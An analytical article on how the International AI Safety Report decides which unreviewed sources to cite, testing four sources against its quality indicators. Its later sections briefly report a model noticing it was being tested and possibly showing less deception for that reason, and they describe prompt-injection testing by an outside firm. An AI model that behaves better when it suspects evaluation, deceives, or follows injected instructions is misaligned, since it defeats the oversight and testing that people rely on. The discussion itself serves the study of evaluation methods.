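# How the International AI Safety Report Decides Which Preprints and Unreviewed Sources to Cite

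## The Report and the literature it has to work from

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a series of publications for policymakers that summarise research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI systems that can perform many kinds of tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The Report cites journal articles and conference papers, but also many documents that did not need an independent expert's approval before publication, such as drafts on public servers, think-tank reports, web pages and companies' accounts of their own products.

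The series originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The countries there agreed to support a report on the science of "frontier AI", the most advanced systems of the time, and the British government commissioned Bengio to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement of 2 November, sets out the Report's mandate, which is to "summarise the best of existing research" without producing new material or making policy or regulatory recommendations. The Report therefore depends entirely on what other people have published and on which of that work its writers trust.

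The UK government (2024) published an interim edition on 17 May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts, and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026 with over 100. Two shorter Key Updates came out between the full editions. In the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that AI can change significantly within months or even weeks, too fast for a yearly publication. The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025).

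The writers, and ultimately Bengio as Chair, decide what goes into the Report. No government or journal editor decides whether a paper is included. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the "principles and procedures" for producing the Report. The Chair appoints a writing group to draft the text, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international bodies comments on the drafts. The Chair then has the final say on scope, content and wording. Panel members who still disagree with a near-final version can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. These rules formally covered only the interim edition and its successor, but the February 2026 edition describes much the same arrangement. Its writing team had "full discretion" under the Chair's leadership, and the Panel gave only technical feedback.

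That edition also narrowed its subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out topics its predecessor had covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues explain the focus by what they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly but evidence about their effects comes slowly, so a government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. The writers chose to concentrate on emerging risks because the dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest. They describe the evidence as uneven. It is robust for harms from AI-generated media or software vulnerabilities, but for some other risks it consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. The narrower scope probably made sources harder to choose, because reviewed work has had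 the least time to accumulate on the newest questions.

### Peer review, preprints and grey literature

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a paper to independent experts before deciding whether to accept it. The reviewers look for errors, judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and may ask for changes. They seldom repeat the experiments, so acceptance does not establish that a finding is true. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review, usually on arXiv, a free online repository with more than two million papers. Grey literature means documents issued outside journals, conference proceedings and academic books, such as blog posts and reports from companies, governments and think tanks. It includes the system card (or model card), in which a developer describes its own AI model and the tests it ran on it. Usage varies a little,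 and *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety tests, also counts preprints as grey literature.

An AI paper can pass peer review without appearing in a journal, because the field's main reviewed outlets are annual conferences. Whether a paper appeared in a journal is therefore a worse guide to whether it was reviewed than in many other sciences. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how published research treats safety, collected 69,344 papers that ten major conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. One of the conferences, NeurIPS, accepted 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025.

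A paper also often exists in more than one version. Many authors post to arXiv while they wait for a conference's decision, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) excludes arXiv from its data partly to avoid counting such papers twice. Other researchers often keep citing the arXiv version after the conference has accepted the paper. An arXiv entry in a reference list may therefore refer to an unreviewed draft or to a paper that has passed peer review, and readers can't tell which from the entry alone. Counting every arXiv entry as unreviewed will overstate the number of unreviewed sources.

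arXiv itself has also become stricter about some kinds of paper. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* reports that its computer science section now takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them. Moderators used to admit them at their own discretion. arXiv gave as its reason a flood of papers, which generative AI had made worse by making such texts quick to write. Papers with new experimental results, which a synthesis of evidence needs most, do not fall under the new requirement.

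Company documents are a harder case. Developers test new models internally before release, and outsiders usually learn the results from the model's system card, which no journal reviews. Developers sometimes submit a paper about a model, but rarely to a journal. Nature Asia's *Volume 645 Number 8081*, the contents page of a September 2025 issue of *Nature*, describes DeepSeek-R1, by the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the first major large language model to be published after a journal's peer review. The reviewed article came out about eight months after the January preprint it updated, when users had already downloaded the model 10.9 million times. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the article's supplementary material disclosed for the first time what R1 had cost to train, the equivalent of US$294,000.

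Studies of the research literature often miss company documents. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) analyzed 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability. It had to take work by the developers Anthropic and OpenAI from the companies' own websites, because OpenAlex, a large open index of research, omits papers published there, and it still excluded system cards.

### How much of the evidence has passed review

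The available counts each cover only one part of the field. The highest unreviewed share among them is in the security of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) examines 50 papers on this very new subject, 45 of them from 2024 or later. Ten had appeared in peer-reviewed venues, 37 were preprints, and three were laboratory publications or project pages. The study treats findings as established where several peer-reviewed papers agree, and a claim from a single preprint as provisional. Its 50 hand-picked papers don't represent AI safety research as a whole, but the Report's focus on emerging risks leads its writers to similarly new subjects.

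The share is lower for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. According to *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, 36% of 195 safety benchmarks circulate only as arXiv preprints. One of them, AdvBench, has more than 2,600 citations. Heavy use brings some scrutiny, since people who build on a test may notice its faults, but they may also carry those faults into their own results.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, included only peer-reviewed research for the sake of quality and rigour, and acknowledges that this left out a significant portion of the field. AI safety work often appears first on arXiv, and some communities in the field do much of their arguing on online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

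People who write about AI policy have also come to rely on preprints. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that an October 2025 study of this literature by Suh and Byrne found that the citation of preprints rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. A companion study with the same lead author suggests that the 40% is the share of papers that cite at least one preprint, rather than the share of citations that go to preprints. That study, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025), searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for papers from the United States, Europe and South Korea with the keywords "AI" and "policy". It then counted the papers whose reference lists contained at least one arXiv entry, so a paper that cites one preprint counts the same as a paper that cites forty.

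| Year | United States | Europe | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | 31.4% | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| 2020 | 28.5% | 22.0% | 24.7% |
| 2021 | 43.6% | 31.3% | 41.3% |
| 2023 | 50.4% | 40.9% | 44.9% |
| 2024 | 37.8% | 38.4% | 42.2% |

*Share of AI-policy papers citing at least one arXiv preprint, from the yearly counts of Suh and colleagues.*

Adding up the counts for the three regions gives about 4% for 2015 and 38% for 2024. These are close to the 5% and 40% of the October study, so the headline figure probably measures the same thing, the share of papers that cite at least one preprint. The May study covers academic papers and explicitly excludes official policy documents. It relies on one database and applies no statistical tests, and Suh and colleagues did not examine the quality of the preprints. Their filter would also count a reviewed paper as a preprint if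 someone cited its arXiv version. Some of the numbers are inconsistent. The European rate for 2024 is 38.4% in the table of yearly counts but 48.1% in the discussion. Errors of this size cannot account for the overall rise, but they make the exact level less reliable. The rise also did not continue everywhere, since the American rate fell by more than twelve points in 2024.

Tran and colleagues measure the share of citations that go to preprints more directly. They extracted the sources from 2,664 public comments about AI that companies, universities, civil society groups and others sent to US federal agencies, and recorded whether each research paper had passed peer review by the day the comment was submitted. Preprints made up 1,867 of 4,451 research citations, or 41.9%. They note that this is close to Suh and Byrne's 40%, but the two studies probably count different things, in which case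 the match is partly a coincidence. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% when universities cited theirs, though this comes from an exploratory analysis with only 117 business citations.

The same study found that 401 of 921 distinct preprints (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Earlier research had put the rate for computer science at up to 66%, and Tran and colleagues attribute the gap to recent preprints having had less time to pass peer review. Failure to appear in a reviewed venue is weak evidence that a paper is bad, because some authors never submit, and company researchers in particular may have little need to publish in a journal.

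Journal review can take six months to two years, according to 2013 research cited by Suh and colleagues. Conferences usually decide within a few months, but they accept submissions only at fixed times of the year. According to an abstract from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, AI preprints often precede the reviewed version by months or years. The February 2026 edition drew on evidence published before December 2025. To qualify, a journal article would have had to be finished by the end of 2023 with a two-year delay, or by about June 2025 with a six-month delay. Even the later date is too early for a study of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which the edition lists among its examples of current systems.

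If the writers had accepted only reviewed sources, they would have lost much of the recent evidence, including some that would not have appeared in a journal later. One of the main developments in the February 2026 edition is that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The first-hand accounts of such tests come from the developers, so without system cards and similar documents, the writers could hardly have told policymakers about them.

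An open rule would have let all of this in, along with anything else posted online. Suh and colleagues warn that policymakers and journalists cannot always tell reviewed research from unreviewed, and point to the COVID-19 pandemic, when media and politicians widely cited preprints that nobody had yet validated. A company's test of its own model raises a further problem, because the company has a commercial interest in the result and outsiders often cannot repeat the test. Under an open rule, a minister's adviser reading the Report could not tell from a numbered reference whether independent experts had examined the work or its authors had simply uploaded it.

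## The written rule for admitting sources

The International AI Safety Report can cite a source that has not been peer reviewed, but only if the source is of high quality. The UK government published this rule in the Report's principles and procedures on 1 February 2024, three and a half months before the interim edition came out. The interim edition and the January 2025 edition also list six features of a high-quality source. The opening pages of the February 2026 edition omit this list without explanation.

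### The principles of February 2024

The rule is paragraph 9 of the principles and procedures, which is three sentences long. The UK government wrote there that because the field "is developing at pace", "not all sources used will be peer-reviewed", but that reports should be "rigorous in citing only high-quality sources". The paragraph gives no other reason for the exception. The field's pace is a good reason to cite a new paper that is still under review. It is a weaker reason to cite an old preprint that nobody ever submitted, or a system card, which no journal would review. Paragraph 9 does not distinguish between these sources, so a writer does not have to show that a source is unreviewed because it is new.

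Under paragraph 6, the writers should consider scientific, technical and socio-economic evidence and evaluate it objectively and impartially. Under paragraph 10, they should acknowledge the limitations of the evidence they cite, "where relevant". Paragraph 7 calls for transparency about the sources used and about the interests of "those contributing to outputs". Read literally, that phrase covers the people who produce the Report, not the authors they cite. A writer with shares in an AI company would have to disclose them, but the paragraph doesn't oblige the writers to point out that a company tested its own model. They do mark such sources with an asterisk, which seems to go further than paragraph 7 requires.

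Under paragraph 4, the Report should also be comprehensive about the capabilities and risks in its scope. This is hard to combine with paragraph 9 when a risk is so new that every study of it is weak. Citing those studies would break the rule that sources be high-quality, but without them the writers would have little to tell policymakers about the risk. Paragraph 10 suggests a compromise, which is to cite a weak study and tell readers what is wrong with it. But the principles don't rank these duties, so the writers have to decide when a source is too weak to cite even with a warning.

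The document does not define "high-quality", and nobody has the specific job of checking sources. As Chair, Bengio has the final say on content, so he ultimately decides whether a source is good enough. A member of the Expert Advisory Panel who objected to a source could presumably have the objection noted as a differing view, although the procedure for differing views does not mention sources.

The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, a press release issued the same day, traces the principles to "best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC", the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In the release, Bengio and Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, both promised a report that would bring together "the best scientific research". The release does not mention peer review or say that some of this research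 would be unreviewed.

Paragraph 14 of the principles calls for them to be reviewed and updated before any further reports. Paragraph 15 limits the text below it, which covers how the work is organised and how disputes are handled, to the first two editions, the interim report and its January 2025 successor. The rule on sources is in paragraph 9, above that text, so it did not expire with the January 2025 edition.

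### The six features of a high-quality source

Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim edition of May 2024, repeated paragraph 9 almost word for word and added what the principles lacked, a description of quality. According to its Introduction, the criteria for a high-quality source include the following:

1. The work is an original contribution that advances the field.
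2. Its authors engage comprehensively with the existing scientific literature, refer to other people's work where appropriate, and interpret it accurately.
3. They discuss possible objections to their claims in good faith.
4. They describe their methods clearly and discuss the choice of methods critically.
5. They make the limitations of their methods clear.
6. The work has been influential in the scientific community.

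A peer reviewer would also look for most of these things, so a writer who checks a preprint for them is doing part of the reviewer's job. This is probably the best defence of the rule. An expert who reads a preprint carefully can notice missing methods or a misreading of earlier work, even if no journal has asked for a review. But the writer usually has less time for each paper than a reviewer and cannot ask the authors for changes.

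The list leaves out some of what a reviewer does. No item directly concerns whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, so a paper could have all six features and still be wrong. The list also omits independent replication, access to the data, and who paid for the work. A writer could still consider these, because the word "include" shows that the list is incomplete. Experts would presumably reject a paper they believed to be mistaken, but they would be relying on their own judgement and not on the list.

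Taken literally, the first item would also exclude sources the Report needs. A good literature review may contribute nothing original, yet it can be the best source for the state of a debate. The same is true of official statistics.

The sixth item, influence, is the only one a writer cannot check by reading the work. It depends on how other researchers have received the work, which usually takes time to become clear. The rule makes an exception for unreviewed sources because the field moves quickly, but the newest sources have had the least time to become influential. Some become influential early, as DeepSeek's R1 did well before its journal review. Influence is also an uncertain sign of quality, since researchers may use a popular test such as AdvBench just because others do.

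### From "criteria" to "indicators"

The same six features appear in the Introduction to the January 2025 edition in almost identical words. The main difference is that Bengio replaced "criteria" with "indicators" in the line above them. The Introduction contains no explanation of the change.

In ordinary use, a criterion is a standard that decides whether something qualifies, while an indicator is a sign that it probably does. Suppose researchers post a careful preprint a few weeks before the cut-off date, with clear methods and frankly stated limitations, but hardly anybody has read it yet. If the six features are criteria and a source must meet all of them, the writers cannot cite the preprint because it lacks influence. If the features are indicators, the writers can decide that the other five are enough. They can also reject a famous paper that has all six features if they find an error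 in it.

The change may have made little difference in practice. The interim edition did not require a source to meet every criterion, and it introduced its list with "include", as the later edition did. It already cited material from AI companies for basic facts, such as that GPT-4 and Claude 3 are language models. A company's description of its own product is a sensible source for such a fact, but it would be unlikely to meet all six criteria. "Indicators" therefore probably describes how the writers had used the list from the start more accurately than "criteria" does. In his foreword, Bengio wrote that the experts had worked to "further improve the scientific rigour of all sections" since the interim edition, so he does not seem to have intended a lower standard.

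Changing the criteria to indicators makes the rule harder to enforce. A critic could have challenged a source for lacking one of the criteria. Now the writers can answer that they weighed the indicators together, and no outsider can show that they weighed them wrongly.

The rule is most clearly linked to the finished text in the January 2025 edition. According to the UK government's web page for that edition, the contributors developed it in line with the principles and procedures that the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel had agreed. The edition contains the list and the admission that some sources are unreviewed. It shows which standard the writers accepted, but not how strictly they applied it to any particular source.

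### The Key Updates and the February 2026 edition

The list had already disappeared by October 2025. Neither the first nor the second Key Update contains it or any other general rule for choosing sources, though both explain the asterisk in a note above the references. The omission is not very surprising in short publications that supplement a full edition, and the writers may have assumed that the January rule still held.

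Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) still cared about peer review. In *First Key Update*, they warned that a concrete evidence base was lacking on whether AI could help people develop biological weapons, and that many studies had been neither peer reviewed nor independently replicated. Paragraph 10 calls for this kind of warning. It is also more useful to a policymaker than a general statement in an introduction, because it appears beside the claims it affects.

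The February 2026 edition is a full edition, so the absence of the list is more significant there. On the choice of evidence, its Introduction gives only the cut-off date and a remark by Bengio and colleagues that they used "a broad range" of scientific, technical and socioeconomic work. That phrase describes the variety of the evidence, not its quality. Neither the Introduction nor the "About this Report" page includes the six features, the commitment to high-quality sources, or the statement that some sources are unreviewed. The glossary defines "model card" but not "peer review" or "preprint".

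| Publication | On unreviewed sources | Standard for sources |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and procedures, February 2024 | Not all sources will be peer-reviewed | Only high-quality sources, with no definition |
| Interim edition, May 2024 | Not all sources are peer-reviewed | Only high-quality sources, with six "criteria" |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Not all sources are peer-reviewed | Only high-quality sources, with six "indicators" |
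| Key Updates, October and November 2025 | No general statement | None |
| Second full edition, February 2026 (opening pages) | No general statement | None, but "a broad range" of evidence |

*How the wording of the rule changed between February 2024 and February 2026.*

The Introduction to the 2026 edition has a section on changes since the previous one, which mentions new forecasts, scenarios and a standard layout for each chapter section, but not the removal of the list. Bengio wrote in the foreword that the changes were meant to make the Report "more useful and accessible", so the writers may have cut the list because they thought few policymakers would read a passage on method. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl also took over as lead writers for the 2026 edition. In both 2024 and January 2025, Sören Mindermann had been scientific lead and Daniel Privitera lead writer. New lead writers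 often reorganise an introduction, but there is no evidence that this is why the list was removed.

The new forecasts and scenarios would have fitted the list badly. The writers developed the forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute and the scenarios with the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Bengio described this work as new research, so it could not yet have been influential, and forecasts depend on judgements that nobody can check until the forecast date. It is unknown whether this influenced the decision to drop the list.

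Some evidence suggests that paragraph 9 still applied while the writers were preparing the 2026 edition. The UK government's web page for the principles presents them as the way the Report will ensure transparency and "evidence-based evaluation", and refers to the second publication as still to come. As of October 2025, a few months before the second full edition, the page recorded only one update since February 2024, a new list of panel members on 4 July 2025. The review that paragraph 14 calls for had therefore not led to a new version on that page. A revised text could have appeared elsewhere, since the government had announced that updates and future reports would move to the Report's own website, but none has come to light. The old rule probably remained in force by default, but the opening pages of the 2026 edition do not mention the principles and procedures.

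Those pages do describe the outside review in detail. Experts on each subject reviewed early drafts. The Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society then reviewed a consolidated version, and the writers used their comments "where appropriate". Readers of the 2026 edition therefore have to rely more on this review than on a test of each source. The review can catch bad sources, because specialists who know the literature will recognise a discredited paper, but the published description does not include checking sources among the reviewers' tasks. Some reviewers also came from companies whose documents the Report cites, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

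In the acknowledgements, the writers thank José Luis León Medina, the only person named in connection with the references, for help with "quality control and formatting of citations". Both Key Updates contain the same credit. "Quality control" may mean checking that each reference is complete and its link works, or something more demanding. The first is more likely because the phrase appears next to "formatting".

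### What the rule leaves to the writers

Even the most detailed versions of the rule, from 2024 and January 2025, describe what a good source looks like but not how the writers should find one. The introductions to those editions give no search method, such as a list of databases or keywords. Suh and colleagues published theirs, so other researchers can repeat the search and see what it missed, which they can't do for the Report. In his foreword to the interim edition, Bengio acknowledged that it had no doubt failed to capture some evidence and perspectives, and he asked for feedback. Feedback helps fill gaps, but only when critics know what is missing.

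The rule excludes no type of source, so a blog post, news article or company announcement can qualify if the writers consider it good enough. With a stricter rule, such as the peer-review requirement in *AI Safety for Everyone*, an outsider can look up each reference to check that it complies. The Report's rule admits more evidence, but it is much harder to check.

The rule also does not set a minimum number of indicators or rank them by importance. One writer might accept a source with three of the six features while another insists on five, and both would be following the rule. Nor does the rule require stronger evidence for more important claims, though a writer could reasonably want better evidence for the likelihood of a biological attack than for a model's release date.

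The reference lists show which sources the writers accepted, but the introductions don't point to any record of those they rejected. This matters most where researchers disagree. If ten preprints address a question and the Report cites only the four that agree, readers who check those four may find nothing wrong with them, and would notice the problem only if they knew about the other six. Paragraph 8 of the principles offers some protection, since under it the writers should acknowledge disagreement among experts and present it objectively. Paragraph 3 goes further and calls for an open and publicly known process, subject only to government confidentiality and security classification. Neither exception seems to apply to a list of search terms, so the writers could publish far more about their choices without breaking their own rules.

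A stricter procedure, such as scoring every source on six features and recording each rejection, would have left the experts less time for reading and drafting. They produced the interim edition in about six months, and its Introduction refers to the "limited timeframe" for writing. A rigid threshold could also have excluded the only evidence on a new risk. These are good reasons to let experts use their judgement, but weaker reasons not to publish an account, perhaps a page long, of how they used it.

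The writers have explained the rule only briefly, and the only reason given in the principles and in the 2024 and January 2025 editions is that the field moves quickly. Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera, Clare and Prunkl do not seem to have said publicly how the writers applied the six features, whether anyone scored sources against them, or how often a source failed. The 2026 edition had more than 30 writers, working in areas as different as cyberattacks and the labour market. Without a shared procedure, they probably followed the habits of their own disciplines, and an economist and a computer scientist may disagree about when a preprint is good enough to cite.

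## Testing a source against the six indicators

The test below applies the six indicators, as worded in January 2025, to four sources that Bengio and colleagues cite in the February 2026 edition. That edition's Introduction does not include the indicators, and there is no evidence that the writers assessed the sources this way.

In the August 2025 preprint *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested a way to make safer open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) contains the company's own tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and seven co-authors, is a report on companies that rent out computing power. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, published it. Midjourney's *V7 Alpha* is a two-minute announcement of an image generator.

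### Applying the indicators one at a time

A reader can partly judge originality from the document. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents related to dangerous biology removed. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. The closest earlier study they describe used models with at most 500 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and attacks of at most 500 training steps. Their own models had 6.9 billion parameters and their attacks ran for up to 10,000 steps, so even a writer new to the subject can see what they added. Only a specialist would know whether they had missed another team that did the same thing first.

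Engagement with the literature is easy to see but hard to verify. O'Brien and colleagues review earlier work on five subjects, from data filtering to formal arguments that a system is safe. To find out whether they interpret that work accurately, a writer would have to read the papers they cite, though checking three or four would be a reasonable compromise. Anthropic cites the papers behind several of its tests in footnotes but does not survey earlier research.

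To judge whether a paper discusses objections in good faith, a writer needs to know the objections. Two other teams had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to attack, which seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues report these findings and tested one of the other teams' models themselves. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. They present this as speculation. They also ask whether resisting 10,000 steps is enough, and concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps could easily run thousands more.

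Anthropic faced a more awkward objection because Claude Sonnet 4.5 often noticed it was being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would look safer than it is. In about 13% of the conversations from an automated testing tool, the model refused or remarked that something was suspicious. Anthropic discusses the problem at length and replies that the model also behaved well in ordinary use by staff and early customers. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, largely accepted that reply but added that the problem also affected results where Anthropic does not mention it. A writer without experience of such tests would probably have missed those further effects.

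Methods are the easiest thing to check from the document alone, at least when the authors describe them fully. O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with a multiple-choice test and found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a second test that does not show the choices together. The indicators call for this kind of critical discussion of methods. The team also released its code and models, so other researchers can repeat much of the work.

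Anthropic explains many of its tests well enough for a reader to follow them but not to repeat them, because some of the test material and scoring tools are internal. One of the better descriptions is of a test for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page to trick an AI system. The security company Gray Swan ran this test on 23 models and counted an attack scenario as successful if at least one of up to ten attempts worked. Bengio and colleagues chart the results, but their caption describes them more loosely as "the proportion of successful attacks within 10 attempts". If one attempt in ten works, the success rate per attempt is 10%, but Gray Swan would count the scenario as a success. A reader can notice this difference only because Anthropic defined the measure.

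A passage on limitations is also easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only text models of one size and used harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering failed when the attacker supplied the missing information in the prompt, and no defence they tried withstood this attack combined with fine-tuning. Anthropic notes that it ran its simplest safety tests only in English and that its comparison with other companies' models is uncertain.

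An expert still has to decide how much the limitations matter. A study does better on this indicator by admitting its weaknesses, so a poor study that lists its problems frankly can do as well as a good one. Anthropic's card, for example, reports two limitations in its summaries from outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, received an early version of the model on 22 September 2025, and the card is dated the same month, so the institute had about a week. Apollo Research, a non-profit that also tested the model, could not rule out that the low rates of deception it found were partly due to the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing both limitations, but they make its safety results less convincing.

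### Influence and the newest work

Influence is a poor indicator for an exception meant for new work. *Deep Ignorance* was less than four months old at the December 2025 cut-off, and Anthropic's system card was only about two months old. For citations to show any influence by then, other researchers would have had to read these sources, do their own work and publish it. The report by Heim and his co-authors had been out for at least eleven months, which gives it an advantage over the two newer sources on this indicator.

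Press coverage can appear quickly, but it is evidence of public interest and doesn't show that scientists relied on a source's results. About a week after Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card came out, Fortune (2025) reported on the model's awareness of being tested. Journalists are also more likely to cover a well-known company than an unknown research group, so counting press attention as influence would give famous companies an advantage unrelated to the quality of their tests.

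The Report treats influence as a sign of quality, but its own citations can also create that influence. *Deep Ignorance*, a preprint by O'Brien and colleagues, opens with a quotation from the January 2025 edition, and the 2026 edition cites the preprint in three sections. A citation in a government-backed report probably brings a paper new readers, so by the next edition *Deep Ignorance* may be influential partly because the Report cited it.

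The preprint has other close ties to the Report. Stephen Casper, joint first author of *Deep Ignorance*, was in the writing group for both full editions, and his co-author Stella Biderman was an informal reviewer of the second. Seven of the ten authors, including Casper, list an affiliation with the UK AI Security Institute, which supplies part of the Report's secretariat. These ties aren't evidence against the experiment, since in a small field the people who know a subject best have often written the papers on it. But none of the six indicators requires a writer to consider whether a colleague wrote the source, and the asterisk in the reference list marks only work from for-profit AI companies.

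The writers could avoid the worst of the conflict by considering influence only for older work. A lack of citations is a reason to doubt a three-year-old preprint but means very little for one that is three months old.

### Four sources from the February 2026 edition

The table gives a rating for each source. The ratings of Heim's report are based on its entry in the reference list and the sentence it supports, which are probably all that most readers of the Report would check.

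| Indicator | O'Brien and colleagues (preprint) | Anthropic (system card) | Heim and co-authors (think-tank report) | Midjourney (product page) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original contribution | Yes: larger models and longer attacks than the closest earlier study | Yes: new tests of a model that few outsiders could study before release | Probably: the title points to a specific idea about cloud companies and regulation | No: a new product, but no research |
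| Engagement with the literature | Yes: reviews five areas of earlier work | Partly: cites papers behind its tests, without a survey | Open: needs the full text | No: no references |
| Discussion of objections | Yes: tests and tries to explain conflicting findings | Partly: discusses test awareness, but a critic found gaps | Open: needs the full text | No: asks users for feedback, but answers no objection |
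| Clear methods | Yes: detailed, with public code and models | Partly: clear definitions, but some tests are internal | Open: needs the full text, and a policy argument may involve no experiment | No: claims better images without describing a test |
| Clear limitations | Yes: a full section, plus failed experiments | Yes: many, including some that weaken its main results | Open: needs the full text | Barely: "probably a few weaknesses", which it does not name |
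| Influence | Too early: under four months before the cut-off | Too early: quick press coverage, which is a different thing | Possible: at least eleven months before the cut-off | No sign of scientific influence |

*An outsider's ratings of four sources against the January 2025 indicators.*

*Deep Ignorance* does well on every indicator except influence, and a careful writer could cite it with some confidence. The system card has mixed results, and Midjourney's announcement fails on almost every indicator.

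Heim's report is hard to judge from its entry, but the claim it supports is modest. Bengio and colleagues cite it for the point that the first stage of training needs large amounts of computing power and data, and is therefore sensitive to policies that affect access to them. A reader can follow this reasoning without seeing an experiment. For the same sentence, they also cite the preprint *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Heim and two of his co-authors helped write that preprint too, and its first author, Girish Sastry, is in the Report's writing group. The two sources are therefore not fully independent, and a writer who applies the indicators to one source at a time will miss this.

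### Existence and findings

Despite its poor rating, Midjourney's announcement is a sensible source for its purpose. Bengio and colleagues cite it only in a table of types of general-purpose AI, where V7 is an example of an image generator. Readers need to know that the product exists, and its maker is well placed to confirm that.

An independent source would not necessarily be better for such a fact. Engadget's *Midjourney launches its new V7 AI image model* confirms the release and attributes the claims about image quality to the company, but it is less reliable than the announcement on one feature. Midjourney describes a "Draft Mode" that makes images ten times faster at half the cost, while Engadget reported that it works at "half the speed". Peer review makes little difference here either. The writers cite a journal article that compares the video generators Pika and Runway, but the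 companies' websites would have shown equally well that the products exist.

A citation meant only to show that a system exists can still be wrong. In the same table, the writers give three reference numbers for The AI Scientist-v2, a system that automates research. Two of them lead to product pages for other AI agents, Manus and Google DeepMind's Project Mariner. The writers probably removed these two examples from the table but left their reference numbers behind. The mistake is harmless, but no test of source quality would have caught it, because nothing is wrong with the sources.

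Midjourney's page would be a bad source for a finding. The company claims there that V7 draws hands and bodies with "significantly better coherence". To support this in the Report, the writers would need to know which prompts the testers used, how many images they compared and who judged them. The announcement includes none of this. A claim about risk or effectiveness needs methods that readers can inspect, because otherwise they can't tell whether it was measured or is just advertising.

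Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card both for facts about the company and for a test result. In the table of AI types, the card shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 exists. It also supports the statement that in 2025 Anthropic began analysing model internals to study a model's awareness of its situation and its "intent". The company is the best authority on what its own staff did, although outsiders cannot see what it left out. The prompt-injection chart uses the card to report how often attacks succeed, and for that finding the reader should want to know who ran the test and what counted as a success. A single verdict on the card's quality would be misleading, because it is an excellent source for the model's existence and a weaker one for attack success rates.

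The 2026 edition cites *Deep Ignorance* for the claim that removing harmful examples from training data can prevent hostile fine-tuning "10 times more effectively" than defences added later. In the preprint, O'Brien and colleagues measured how much further training their filtered models withstood before regaining the missing knowledge. The models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (small units of text), over ten times more than existing defences. The figure therefore describes how long an attack the models survived in one set of biology experiments, not how many attackers would succeed. The indicators can help writers recognise a good source, but they do not test whether a sentence in the Report matches that source.

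The written rule does not distinguish between the two uses, because paragraph 9 of the principles and the six indicators both concern the quality of a source as a whole. In the January 2025 list, Bengio refers to "the methods employed for its analysis", which assumes that every source contains an analysis. Under a strict reading, the writers should not have cited Midjourney's page, and readers would have lost an easy way to check that V7 exists.

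The writers seem to have made this distinction in practice, since they take only the product's name from the page. They could add the distinction to the rule in one sentence. A source cited only for a plain fact about its publisher's own product would not need to meet the indicators, but a source cited for a risk or the effectiveness of a safeguard would at least have to describe its methods and limitations. Outsiders could then check whether the writers had followed the rule.

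### A blog post as evidence

The difference is less clear when a source supports a general statement about what companies do. In a table on the stages of AI development, Bengio and colleagues write that "Developers often gather and analyse user feedback, track impact and performance metrics" and improve their systems after release. The only source they cite for this is *Safe beyond Sale* (2024), a post by M. Stein and C. Dunlop on the blog of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how AI affects society.

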